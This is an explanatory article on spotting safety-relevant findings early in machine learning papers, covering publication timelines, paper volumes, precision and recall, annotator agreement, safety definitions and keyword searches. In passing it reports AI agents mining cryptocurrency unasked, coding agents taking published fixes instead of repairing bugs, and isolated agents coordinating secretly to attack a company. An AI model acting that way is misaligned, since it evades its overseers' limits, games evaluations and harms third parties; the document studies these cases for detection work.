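# Early detection of safety-relevant results in machine learning publications

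## The flow of machine learning papers and what early detection means

Early detection of safety-relevant results is the practice of searching new machine learning papers for findings that bear on harm from AI systems, soon enough to act on them. Nearly every AI system in wide use is built with machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers, AI companies, public institutes and newsletter writers all do some of this searching. It is hard because far more papers are published than anyone can read, and some important findings appear in papers on other topics.

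A *safety-relevant result* is a finding that should change what informed people believe or do about harm from AI systems, whatever the paper's main subject. For example, a paper might show that after a popular method removes a model's knowledge about toxins, an hour of further training restores it. Anyone who relies on the method should then stop. *AI safety research* is defined by topic and covers papers whose main subject is making AI systems safe. A paper on a slightly better way of teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests belongs to this category, though it may contain nothing that would change an informed reader's mind. An *incidental result* is a safety-relevant result in a paper whose main subject is something else. For example, a paper on compressing a model to make it cheaper to run might mention in an appendix that the compressed version refuses fewer harmful requests. A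 real case is the ROME paper, which is about training software agents but also reports that one agent began mining cryptocurrency. People disagree about where the lines between these categories fall, but rough distinctions are enough to trace how a result becomes public.

### From preprint to press

Most machine learning results first become public as preprints, which are papers released before other researchers have reviewed them, usually on arXiv, a free public server. Its moderators check whether a submission is a plausible research paper in the right category, but they do not peer-review it. A paper normally appears within a few working days of submission.

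Authors often send the same paper to a conference at about the same time. Conferences matter more than journals in machine learning, and the best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Several reviewers read each paper, and an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs their reviews. For 2026, NeurIPS set a full-paper deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September, four and a half months later. Its calendar lists the conference itself for 6 to 13 December, seven months after the deadline.

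Reviews can come out before decisions. ICLR set a submission deadline of 25 September 2026 for its 2027 conference and planned to release reviews on 5 November, about six weeks later. It also allows public discussion during review and afterwards makes even rejected papers public, under their authors' names. Rejected papers are useful to anyone searching for safety-relevant results because they may still report true and alarming findings.

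The sequence can take much longer for journal papers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI developers disclose about their models, appeared as a preprint in October 2023. It is on the list of journal papers that NeurIPS (2026) chose for presentation in December, more than three years later.

Meanwhile scholarly search engines such as Google Scholar index the preprint, typically within days or weeks. Citations are slower, because somebody has to read the paper, do further work and write it up. On a busy topic the first may come within weeks; a count high enough to make a paper stand out usually takes a year or more. (These are rules of thumb, unlike the conference dates.)

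Press coverage can come at any point in this order. A reporter may write about a company's announcement the day it comes out and never hear of a preprint that contradicts it. NeurIPS (2026) now asks for a plain-language summary of each accepted paper, in at most 150 words, for readers including journalists and policymakers. But only accepted papers get one, so a preprint posted at the May deadline would have been public for more than four months before its authors had reason to write a summary.

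Some of the most important work skips most of these steps. *Rejoinder* (2026), a statisticians' defence of peer review, observes that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and other leading developers release much of their research in reports too time-sensitive for peer review. Developers also publish system cards, their own reports on a model's abilities, tests and risks, usually on the day they release the model. These documents are not tied to the conference calendar, so a searcher who follows only conferences will miss them.

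### How much there is to read

The United Nations University (UNU) tracks AI papers on arXiv. UNU's *Stop Drowning in AI Information* gives a total of 115,471 from January 2025 to 8 February 2026 and puts the average at roughly 275 a day. That average is slightly low. Over the period's 404 days, the total works out to about 286 a day, or 400 for each of the five days a week on which arXiv announces new papers. June 2025 was the busiest month, with 11,664. The three largest categories were machine learning, computer vision and language processing, but together they held only 63% of the papers, so a search confined to them would miss more than a third. The total would change with a different definition of an AI paper.

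Conference submissions have grown faster than most organisers planned for. The NeurIPS figures below come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reforming peer review. The ICML figures come from Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* and the ICML (2026) fact sheet. For ICLR, the 2025 count comes from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) and the 2026 count from ICLR (2026).

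| Conference | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 21,575 | 30,709 | |
| ICML | 12,107 | 24,661 | |
| ICLR | 11,603 | 19,525 | about 60,000 |

The last figure in the table is the least certain. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* says only that submissions look set to exceed 60,000. A social-media post by Hiemstra (2026) also gives 60,000 and repeats a claim that this is more than ICLR received in all its earlier years combined. Organisers will reject some of these papers unread and authors will withdraw others, so the count of valid submissions may end up lower. Counts differ by stage even for finished conferences, which may be why *Rejoinder* gives 26,600 for ICML 2026 while the official fact sheet gives 24,661. Adding up the table would count some papers more than once, because authors often submit a rejected paper to the next conference.

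The growth has been uneven. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics* shows 1,420 submissions to NeurIPS in 2013 and 9,467 in 2020. Submissions then hardly grew until 2022 and have roughly tripled since.

*Rejoinder* argues that the supply of qualified reviewers cannot match the growth in submissions. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* estimates that, at two hours per proper review, NeurIPS 2026 alone needs 184,000 expert hours, or 92 people working full time for a year. Between 2024 and 2025, however, ICLR's list of reviewers doubled while submissions rose by 60%, and the NeurIPS list also grew faster than its submissions, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. These counts don't show how expert the new reviewers are or how many hours they work, and the number of area chairs at ICLR did not keep pace, so papers per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. The growth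 in ICLR's reviewers also seems to have stopped the next year. ICLR reports that 18,054 people wrote reviews for 2026, slightly fewer than were on the 2025 list, while submissions rose by 68%.

ICLR responded by limiting submissions for 2027. Nobody may appear on more than 20, and each author may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. But it also calls many of these submissions excellent, and a searcher who reads only papers by established researchers would have missed them.

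### Machine-written papers

Some of the new volume comes from language models. ICLR complains of "paper-shaped objects" whose nominal authors can neither understand nor verify the main claims. It is hard to establish how common such papers are. *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology Library, cites an August 2025 report that up to 22% of the computer science papers studied showed signs of language-model use. A manual check of 200 of them found that 1% disclosed it. But papers showing signs of use include those where a researcher only asked a model to tidy the English, so the 22% figure is weak evidence of how many papers a model wrote outright.

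Invented references are firmer evidence, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. For its 2026 conference, ICLR ran a program that extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. The program raised many false alarms, for instance when a real paper was cited under an English translation of its foreign-language title. At least three people therefore checked each flagged submission before ICLR rejected it. ICLR doesn't report these rejections separately, but it rejected 779 papers for violations of every kind, so the confirmed cases are at most 4% of submissions. They give only a minimum for careless machine use, and they miss careful users, who would have removed the false references.

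Duplicate papers also complicate early detection. ICLR (2025) described possible cases in which authors submitted several slightly different versions of one paper, some apparently paraphrased by machine, without mentioning the others. Someone looking for dangerous findings could easily mistake two such versions for independent confirmation.

arXiv has tightened its rules too. Since October 2025 its computer science section has taken review articles (surveys of existing work) and position papers (arguments for a view) only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. The reason, as 404 Media reported, was a flood of papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The rule leaves ordinary experimental papers alone. It does slow down two kinds of paper that help people notice danger: the survey that collects scattered findings, and the essay that argues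 from them. Their authors can still post them elsewhere in the meantime, but a search of arXiv will pick them up months later than before. NeurIPS (2026) took a different line with its own position papers and required that people write them, with AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes.

### Measuring a search

Nobody can read 286 papers a day carefully. At two hours each, they would take 572 hours, or a full day's work for about seventy people. Every search therefore begins with a filter, whether a list of keywords, a program or a researcher skimming titles, and we need a way to describe how well the filter works.

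In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 papers, about three and a half days' worth at arXiv's rate, 20 contain a safety-relevant result and a filter flags 50.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all papers that are relevant before any filtering, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged papers that are relevant, here 15 in 50, or 30%. The other 35 flagged papers are false alarms. *Recall* is the share of all relevant papers that the filter flagged, here 15 in 20, or 75%. A filter that flagged everything would have perfect recall but a precision of only 2%, so neither precision nor recall is very informative alone.

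Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of irrelevant papers that the filter wrongly flags (35 in 980, or 3.6%). Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *b* at 2%, this gives the 30% precision above. If relevant papers were ten times rarer, at 0.2%, the same filter's precision would drop to 4%, or about 24 false alarms for every relevant paper it finds. So a filter that did well on a test collection rich in relevant papers may perform much worse on the daily flow.

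*Detection delay* is the time between a result's publication and when someone able to assess or act on it first notices it. If one of the 15 papers goes online on 1 March and a researcher who could test its claim first reads that claim on 22 March, the delay is 21 days. A download does not count as detection if the reader misses the paragraph containing the result.

### What earliness buys, and its price

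Detecting a result early gives other teams time to replicate it, that is, to repeat the experiment and check whether the finding holds. It also gives developers a chance to change how they train their models. Training a large model can take months and be very expensive, so learning that a training method teaches models to conceal their mistakes is far more useful before a training run than after it. Other companies may need a warning too, because a way around one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors' models. People who want to misuse the method can read the paper as well, so affected models remain vulnerable until their developers fix them.

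Early readers are at a disadvantage because a paper has no reviews, replications or citations on its first day. ICLR describes peer review as judging whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether the finding is new and important, and says that verifying the evidence can take a huge amount of work. Early readers have to do that work alone or act on the paper without it.

Waiting for conference decisions improves precision but lowers recall and delays detection. Suppose the searchers in the invented example look only at papers that a conference has accepted, and that conferences accept 8 of the 15 real finds and 9 of the 35 false alarms. Precision rises from 30% to 47%, but recall falls from 75% to 40%, and at the pace of NeurIPS each find comes four and a half months after submission. The searchers miss seven results that the filter had caught on the first day, because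 reviewers rejected the papers for reasons that may have had nothing to do with safety.

Not waiting takes expert time. The filter in the example flags about 14 papers a day at arXiv's rate, which at two hours each is 28 hours of reading a day, most of it spent on false alarms. Few groups could sustain that for long. The trade is bearable because the possible responses to a flagged paper differ so much in the effort they require. Reading it takes an afternoon and repeating its main experiment may take weeks, while abandoning a training method can be a much greater loss to a developer. A weak early signal can be enough to justify reading the paper, but it is far from enough to justify the other responses.

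## Deciding what counts as a safety-relevant result

In the invented batch of 1,000 papers, 20 were relevant by assumption. In a real batch, people have to read the papers and decide which are relevant using a written criterion, and every later measurement depends on that criterion. Precision and recall compare a filter's choices with the readers' labels. If the criterion leaves out some kind of paper, a filter that misses those papers has no lower recall, while one that selects them has lower precision.

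Most published criteria identify papers about AI safety rather than safety-relevant results, because the groups that wrote them wanted to count or map papers. The criteria are still a good place to start, since these groups set out their rules and in some cases tested them.

### ETO's definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), publishes one of the most detailed definitions. Research counts if it is "focused on" ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world use "with minimal adverse side effects". ETO wrote the definition with CSET analysts for its Research Almanac, an online tool that tracks AI research trends, and revised it over several rounds of staff testing on real articles.

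Under the "focused on" rule, an article counts only if safety is its main subject and its connection to safety is direct. A short "impact assessment" in an otherwise irrelevant article is not enough. A general improvement in accuracy is not enough either, even though accuracy has some bearing on robustness. An article on how to make a system follow a particular ethical theory probably counts, but one arguing that one ethical theory is better than another probably doesn't.

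Developers often don't state a system's "intended function", so ETO has annotators assume that nobody intends what a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, carmakers don't intend their cars to kill people, so research on preventing such deaths qualifies even if no carmaker has stated that goal. "Side effects" covers only what follows directly from the actions of a deployed system, so an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some governments would not count.

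ETO also lists topics that usually qualify, including robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, monitoring and control, and testing in deployment environments. It usually excludes research agendas, studies of AI research itself, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and the use of AI against problems elsewhere, such as crime. Public policy research and papers that rely on benchmark gains to make their case are less likely to qualify. Governance is an included topic, however, so annotators have to distinguish it from public policy. They leave out articles whose relevance is unclear.

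The definition covers a broad range of topics because ETO wanted to include many plausible ideas of AI safety. ETO warns readers with a more specific concern that its figures may describe a different body of work from the one they have in mind. But the "focused on" rule is strict and deliberately excludes incidental results. The ROME paper, for example, fails despite its cryptocurrency-mining agent. The caution about benchmark gains also tends to exclude papers about new abilities, which often present their evidence that way. These choices are sensible for counting a field, but in early detection, a classifier built on ETO's labels would learn to ignore the ROME paper, and if it did flag the paper, its testers would record a false alarm.

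### How often annotators agree

ETO's *Documentation* of its article database reports a test of the definition. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, and their labels matched the first set 75% of the time. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about five percentage points either way.

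Raw agreement includes matches that would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when labels match only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always match. ETO gives no kappa, but the scores it publishes for its classifier imply that annotators marked about 31% of the test articles as relevant. If the double-labelled articles had the same mix, two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²), and kappa would be about 0.4, conventionally the border between fair and moderate agreement. The annotators worked for one organisation and had a definition several pages long.

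A classifier's score against such labels needs careful reading. People often assume that no program can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show that this is false. A simple case explains why. Suppose every article has one correct label and two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

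(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.75,

which gives an *e* of about 15%. A program that was always right would then match either annotator 85% of the time, comfortably above 75%. A program that matched one annotator 95% of the time would be worse, because it would have learned that annotator's mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) makes the general distinction between accuracy, measured against a true label that nobody observes, and agreement with human labels. Many benchmarks have treated the two as the same.

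Labeling errors distort a filter's measured performance more when relevant papers are rare. In the batch of 1,000, annotators with a 15% error rate would miss 3 of the 20 relevant papers and wrongly mark 147 of the other 980. Of the 164 papers labeled relevant, a perfect filter would flag only 17, so its measured recall would be 10%. The actual error rate would probably be lower, because ETO chose articles that might be about safety, many of them hard cases, while most papers in the daily flow are easy to dismiss. But even a 2% error rate on the irrelevant papers would add about 20 false labels, as many as there are relevant papers.

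The calculation also assumes that a correct label exists. ETO says there is no objectively correct answer to whether a given article is AI safety research. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, describes a growing line of work that rejects a single true label for every item. If two annotators disagree because they draw the boundary in different places, asking them to read more carefully won't resolve the disagreement, so somebody has to choose a boundary and write it down.

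### The same papers under two definitions

Two recent studies chose different boundaries, and their overlap shows how much the choice matters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, filtered 102,329 conference papers by keyword and then by language model, and kept 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers into four classes by title and abstract. They then matched titles and found 4,317 papers in both collections. The table leaves out 344 of these, which the earlier study labelled as explainability.

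| Label from Roytburg and Miller | Papers | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 9.6% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 81.1% |

The last four columns give the classes that Silva and Oduro assigned. The studies largely agree about ethics, but of the 1,882 papers that one study classed as safety, the other put only about 510 in that class. The gap isn't there because the model was too strict, since Silva and Oduro told it to choose safety or ethics whenever it was unsure.

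Much of the difference between the studies comes from how they define safety research. Roytburg and Miller count work on making advanced AI systems "robust, reliable, and behave as intended". Silva and Oduro limit the safety class to highly capable systems and to dangers such as misuse, loss of control and help with making weapons. They class uncertainty estimates and the robustness of narrow image-recognition models as reliability. A method that helps a program recognise road signs in fog could therefore count as safety research in one study and reliability research in the other.

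Silva and Oduro say the papers classified as general machine learning use safety vocabulary in another sense. In conservative reinforcement learning, for example, "conservative" describes a cautious way of learning from rewards. If Silva and Oduro are right, many of these classifications are mistakes rather than differences of definition, because Roytburg and Miller told their model to judge a paper's core focus and not just look for keywords. Someone would have to read the papers to find out which model was wrong.

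Each boundary suits its study's purpose. Roytburg and Miller wanted to know how much safety and ethics researchers work together, so they followed the safety community's history. They trace it through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda that included robustness to changed conditions among its five problems. They accept that another taxonomy could have given different numbers. Silva and Oduro chose the narrower meaning because leading developers use it in their safety frameworks to decide which risks to act on. They also wanted to avoid counting ordinary gains in reliability as safety. They criticize this definition and use it to measure how far it leaves out harm to Black communities.

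Neither study offers much evidence on how well people agree. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for two annotators on 120 decisions, but this looks like raw agreement, since 111 matches in 120 is also 0.925. Silva and Oduro compared two language models, and one author labelled the cases where the models differed. They describe the label for how central safety or ethics is to a paper as their weakest. The models agreed on it 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46, although a measure less sensitive to uneven label frequencies gives 0.79. This label is close to the judgement that ETO's "focused on" rule requires.

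### Topic and consequence

A boundary can also depend on who wrote the paper, or why. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they extended an earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. They acknowledge the risk of selection bias, which would be serious for early detection because the search would miss any alarming result published by a group outside the list. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, examines the common view that safety research is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That view is broader than ETO's definition, but it still excludes the ROME paper, which had a different aim.

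The definition of a safety-relevant result is based on consequence, so it depends on what an experiment found, whereas a paper's topic, authorship and aim are settled before anyone runs the experiment. Judging a paper by consequence can therefore give the opposite answer to judging it by those other criteria. For example, Silva and Oduro point to several papers which found that toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A search limited to the safety class would skip these papers because they were framed as ethics, but they are clearly relevant by consequence because they report that protective measures hurt some of the people they should protect.

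Labeling papers by topic has practical advantages, because an annotator can usually judge the topic from a title and abstract, and the label will still be right in ten years. To judge how consequential a paper's results are, a reader has to look at them and know what people believed before.

### A draft criterion

A reader could decide whether a result is consequential by answering five questions about it, assuming the result is true. Checking whether it is true is a separate job.

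1. Did an AI system do something harmful, or clearly against the wishes of its user or developer, that nobody had asked it to do?
2. Did a system show an ability that could help someone cause serious harm, and that informed readers did not know such systems had?
3. Did a safeguard, safety test or training method that other people rely on fail, or hold up where they expected it to fail?
4. Does the result change the best estimate of how common, how severe or how easy to exploit a known danger is?
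5. Can the reader name someone who should change a belief or a decision because of the result, and say what the change is?

A paper passes if the answer is yes to question 5 and to at least one other question. For each yes, the reader copies out the supporting passage, which makes a doubtful answer much easier to dispute. Silva and Oduro required something similar when their model coded how papers treated race.

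Question 1 adapts a test from *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer for a user. In that test, an action counts if it is unsafe, goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect, and results from ambiguity in the instruction rather than an explicit command. Question 1 is looser because an agent that cheats on a test may cause no immediate damage, but people who rely on the test score would still want to know. Question 3 includes good news because it can change decisions too. Any group using the questions should also write down whose harm counts. Only 11% of the safety abstracts that Silva and Oduro examined mentioned harm to people or social groups, so annotators familiar with that literature might overlook such harm.

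*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's language models, clearly qualifies as safety-relevant. ETO's rule would exclude it because its subject is scaling up reinforcement learning. One subsection, however, describes coding agents that were supposed to repair a bug from its description and instead obtained the published fix. The developers had procedures for removing such leaks from the training environments. They then set another agent to look for leaks, and it found many routes that they had not seen during training and that their procedures did not cover. The answers to questions 1 and 3 are yes, assuming that other developers clean their environments in similar ways. The answer to question 5 is that anyone who trains coding agents on such tasks should search for leaks again.

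*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gets the opposite result. It surveys 683 papers on agents that change their own memory, working methods, tools or underlying model. It meets the topic rule because ETO accepts reviews, but the answer to each of the first four questions would probably be no, since it is a guide to existing work. Another survey might pass those questions by combining scattered findings whose overall meaning nobody had noticed.

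The borderline case is *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026). Earlier studies had found that further training, even on harmless data, can erode a chatbot's safety, and the researchers expected the same in agents. They trained four models for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gains remained. The answer to question 3 is yes, because a training method worked where people expected it to fail. Question 5 is harder to answer because the result gives developers who train models in this order some reason to worry less, but results from four models in one setting are a poor reason to skip a safety test after the final round of training. Developers who still run the test have not changed a decision, and may have changed a belief only slightly. It seems best to pass such a paper on, marked as reassuring, so that nobody drops a precaution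 because of one encouraging experiment.

### Objections to judging by consequence

Question 5 asks for a judgement about the future, and people who disagree about the dangers of AI will answer it differently. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count of conference papers, considered scoring each paper's relevance to extreme risks but left the score out because it found that language models were poor at the task and even human judgements were sometimes contradictory. The paper gives no figures for this, and relevance to extreme risk is vaguer than whether a safeguard failed. The finding counts heavily against using a language model for question 5, but much less against using one for the first four questions.

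Answers also depend on what the reader already knows. In November 2026, a month after Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* report, *Maco-RL* (2026) described models that recovered fixes from a project's version history or copied working code from elsewhere in the environment. Some did so during evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. A reader who came to this paper first would probably count it as safety-relevant. Someone who had just read *MiMo-V2.6* might reject it as already known, although a second team seeing the same behaviour is evidence that the problem is widespread. Question 4 is partly meant to catch such confirmations, but it works only if readers record what they thought was already known, and when.

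Nobody has measured how well people agree on these five questions, and a random sample would measure it poorly. At a base rate of 2%, 256 papers would include about five relevant ones, and two annotators who answered no to everything would agree perfectly. Researchers would need a sample with a much higher share of difficult papers than the daily flow, and would need to calculate kappa separately for each question. If annotators agreed on the first four questions but disagreed on the fifth, a group could let screeners answer the first four and leave the fifth to people who know the field.

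## Choosing sources and searching them by keyword

After settling on a criterion, most groups look for papers by watching a few sources and searching them for keywords. Both steps miss relevant papers, and the losses multiply. If the chosen sources carry 80% of relevant results and the keywords catch 60% of those, recall is 48% before anyone reads an abstract.

### Where results appear

| Source | What it adds | When a result appears there |
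|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Most new machine learning papers | A few working days after submission |
| Conference sites | Reviews, decisions and, at ICLR, rejected papers | About six weeks after submission for reviews, four months or more for decisions |
| Bibliographic databases | Journals, other disciplines, citation links | Weeks to months after publication |
| System cards | Developers' own tests of new models | Usually on the day of the model's release |
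| Laboratory and evaluator sites | Incident reports, experiments nobody wrote up as papers | At once, though sometimes weeks after the event |
| Alignment Forum | Early results and arguments from safety researchers | At once |
| Chinese-language journals | Work with no English version | Apparently unmeasured |

arXiv is the obvious place to start. Its computer science section has 40 categories, and authors pick one or more for each paper. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, a CSET comparison of search methods, count six of them as AI: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, language processing, robotics and multiagent systems. Someone looking for safety-relevant results should probably add cryptography and security, where many papers on attacks against language models appear, and computers and society.

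Databases cover far more than arXiv but add papers later. When Roytburg and Miller downloaded two bibliographies in October 2025 to collect conference papers, the papers from that July's ICML were still missing. They also left out arXiv, partly to avoid counting papers twice and partly because nobody had reviewed the preprints. Their approach was reasonable for mapping a field, but an early-detection search built the same way would find papers months late.

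ETO's Merged Academic Corpus combines records of over 280 million articles from five sources, including arXiv, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Automated programs collect new records every week, but some sources update daily and others only quarterly, so a paper that just misses a quarterly update could take three months to appear. As a cautious rule of thumb, ETO treats data from the most recent two years as possibly "materially incomplete". A searcher who finds few papers from 2025 and 2026 on a topic therefore can't conclude that few exist.

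About 51% of the records have no abstract, so a keyword search can match only their titles. The problem is probably much smaller for recent machine learning papers. Roytburg and Miller started from a bibliography without abstracts and obtained them for 97.7% of 49,725 papers, using Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview, a site where many conferences run their reviews. The largest gap was at NeurIPS, where 801 papers still lacked an abstract. When several versions of a paper have different abstracts, ETO keeps the one from the latest version. If a preprint's abstract mentions an alarming finding and the later conference version's abstract leaves it out, the merged record loses it.

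Coverage of Chinese journals has worsened. In 2023 the corpus still drew on China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese database, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to such sources. ETO's AI classifiers also work only on English titles and abstracts. A search in English may still find most Chinese research. Schoeberl and colleagues found authors at Chinese institutions on a quarter of the papers from 13 leading AI conferences, and 96% of all the papers had English text. But such a search misses work published only in Chinese, and there seems to be no estimate of how much of that work is safety-relevant.

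The Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend, publishes posts without a review delay. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) left the Forum and the related site LessWrong out of *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of mostly peer-reviewed safety research, but they call both sites central to certain communities and say that a complete analysis should include them. Posts vary a lot in quality, and many argue for a view without reporting an experiment, so including the Forum speeds up detection but produces many more false alarms.

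### Company and evaluator reports

A search of arXiv and conference sites doesn't cover reports by companies and evaluators, which contained some of the most important results of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its investigation on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This result meets the draft criterion because the agents did something harmful that nobody had asked for and a safeguard failed. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* report, which describes coding agents that obtained published fixes, is another example of a result that came from a developer.

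These documents are awkward to search because they have no common index or categories, and many have no abstract. A system card can run to hundreds of pages and cover dozens of tests, so a keyword such as "safety" matches every card and doesn't help in choosing what to read. The practical method is to keep a list of developers, evaluators and government institutes, check their sites automatically for new documents, and read what appears. This is manageable because a few dozen organisations publish most such reports. New developers have to be added to the list, since their first reports won't appear on any page that the group already watches.

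### Results that nobody publishes

A search cannot find results that researchers keep secret, but a sudden lack of publications can be informative. In the best-known case, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) tried to keep up with uranium research while serving as an air force lieutenant during the war. He had helped discover spontaneous fission, the splitting of uranium atoms without an outside trigger, in 1940. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign publications, which had regularly carried articles on the subject before the war, no longer did. He inferred that the work had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading scientists and officials, including Stalin.

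Flyorov's inference was correct, though its influence is less certain. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* confirms that he wrote to Stalin and to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, in 1942, but leaves open whether Stalin saw the letter. It does not mention the missing articles. Stalin also received a report of the American project early in 1942, so the Soviet programme may not have depended on Flyorov's warning.

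Flyorov was well placed to notice that papers on fission had stopped appearing. Few people worked on fission, he knew the field at first hand, and governments had an obvious reason to hide the work. Machine learning has many thousands of authors, who often abandon topics because they change jobs, lose interest or want to protect a product. Secrecy still affects what is published. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, a count of publications by subfield, note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided to withhold most of its work for security reasons. They suggest that such decisions could help explain the low counts for topics such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training measure without doing the intended task. If a laboratory that used to publish regularly on a dangerous ability stops, it is worth asking its researchers why, but the lack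 of papers alone is weak evidence that they have found something.

### Building a query

A keyword query is a set of words joined by operators. OR matches papers that contain any of the listed words, AND requires all of them, and NOT excludes papers that contain a given word. An asterisk stands for any ending, so "safe*" matches "safe", "safety" and "safeguard".

A keyword list usually starts with a few *seed terms* that clearly belong to the subject. CSET researchers started with terms such as "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" when they built their list of AI keywords in 2019 and 2020. According to Schoeberl and colleagues, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for the seeds, noted which other terms occurred in the same papers, and checked the contexts in which those terms appeared. They kept the terms that tended to occur in relevant papers and repeated the process,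 ending with 104 English terms and 35 Chinese ones. For safety-relevant results, the seeds could come from the draft criterion, such as "reward hacking" for question 1 or "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) for question 3.

Researchers often give one problem several names, so a keyword search should include synonyms. For reward hacking, Juric and colleagues also searched for "wireheading", "reward tampering" and "reward gaming". Wildcards help with variant endings but not with prefixes, so "safe*" doesn't match "unsafe" and "align*" doesn't match "misaligned". They can also match unrelated words. For example, "harm*" matches "harmonic" as well as "harmful", so it is better to list the wanted forms separately.

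The next step is to reduce false alarms, either by excluding papers that contain certain words or by requiring extra words. Juric and colleagues mostly required extra words. Their query for value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values, also required "artificial" and "ethics". That removes many irrelevant papers, but it also removes any technical paper on value alignment without the word "ethics". Excluding words can be just as damaging. Adding "NOT ethics" to a safety query would discard many papers on bias, including some that report how safety filters harm speakers of African American English.

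Juric and colleagues revised each query until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant. This tests only precision, so a very narrow query can pass, and they don't report how many relevant papers theirs missed. They also dropped some subjects, such as verifiability, because they could not find a precise enough query. Readers of their counts could easily assume that no one had researched the missing subjects.

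To estimate a query's recall, a group needs relevant papers that it found without using the query. It can then run the query and check which of these papers are missing from the results. Each missing paper suggests a new term, but after the group adds those terms, the same papers no longer give a fair test. It is safer to split the known papers in half at the start, revise the query using one half, and measure recall on the other.

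### The "Mind the Gap!" list

Roytburg and Miller took their keywords from surveys of safety and ethics research and asked a graduate researcher in each field to review the lists. They report 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. Of the 102,329 conference papers, 11,831 matched at least one term. A language model then filtered out nearly half of these, leaving a final set of 6,442.

The model kept 98% of the keyword matches from ICLR (602 of 613) but only 35% of those from the language-processing conferences (2,156 of 6,174). Some of the keywords, such as "testing", "validation" and "transparency", are common words with many uses, but this doesn't explain why the proportion was so much higher for ICLR. A keyword list that works well on one source still needs to be tested separately on the next.

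Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The safety terms matched 68 of the safety papers, or 91%. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be between 82% and 95%. The 91% is also likely to be an overestimate, because the safety papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, and those surveys were less likely to include papers that used other vocabulary.

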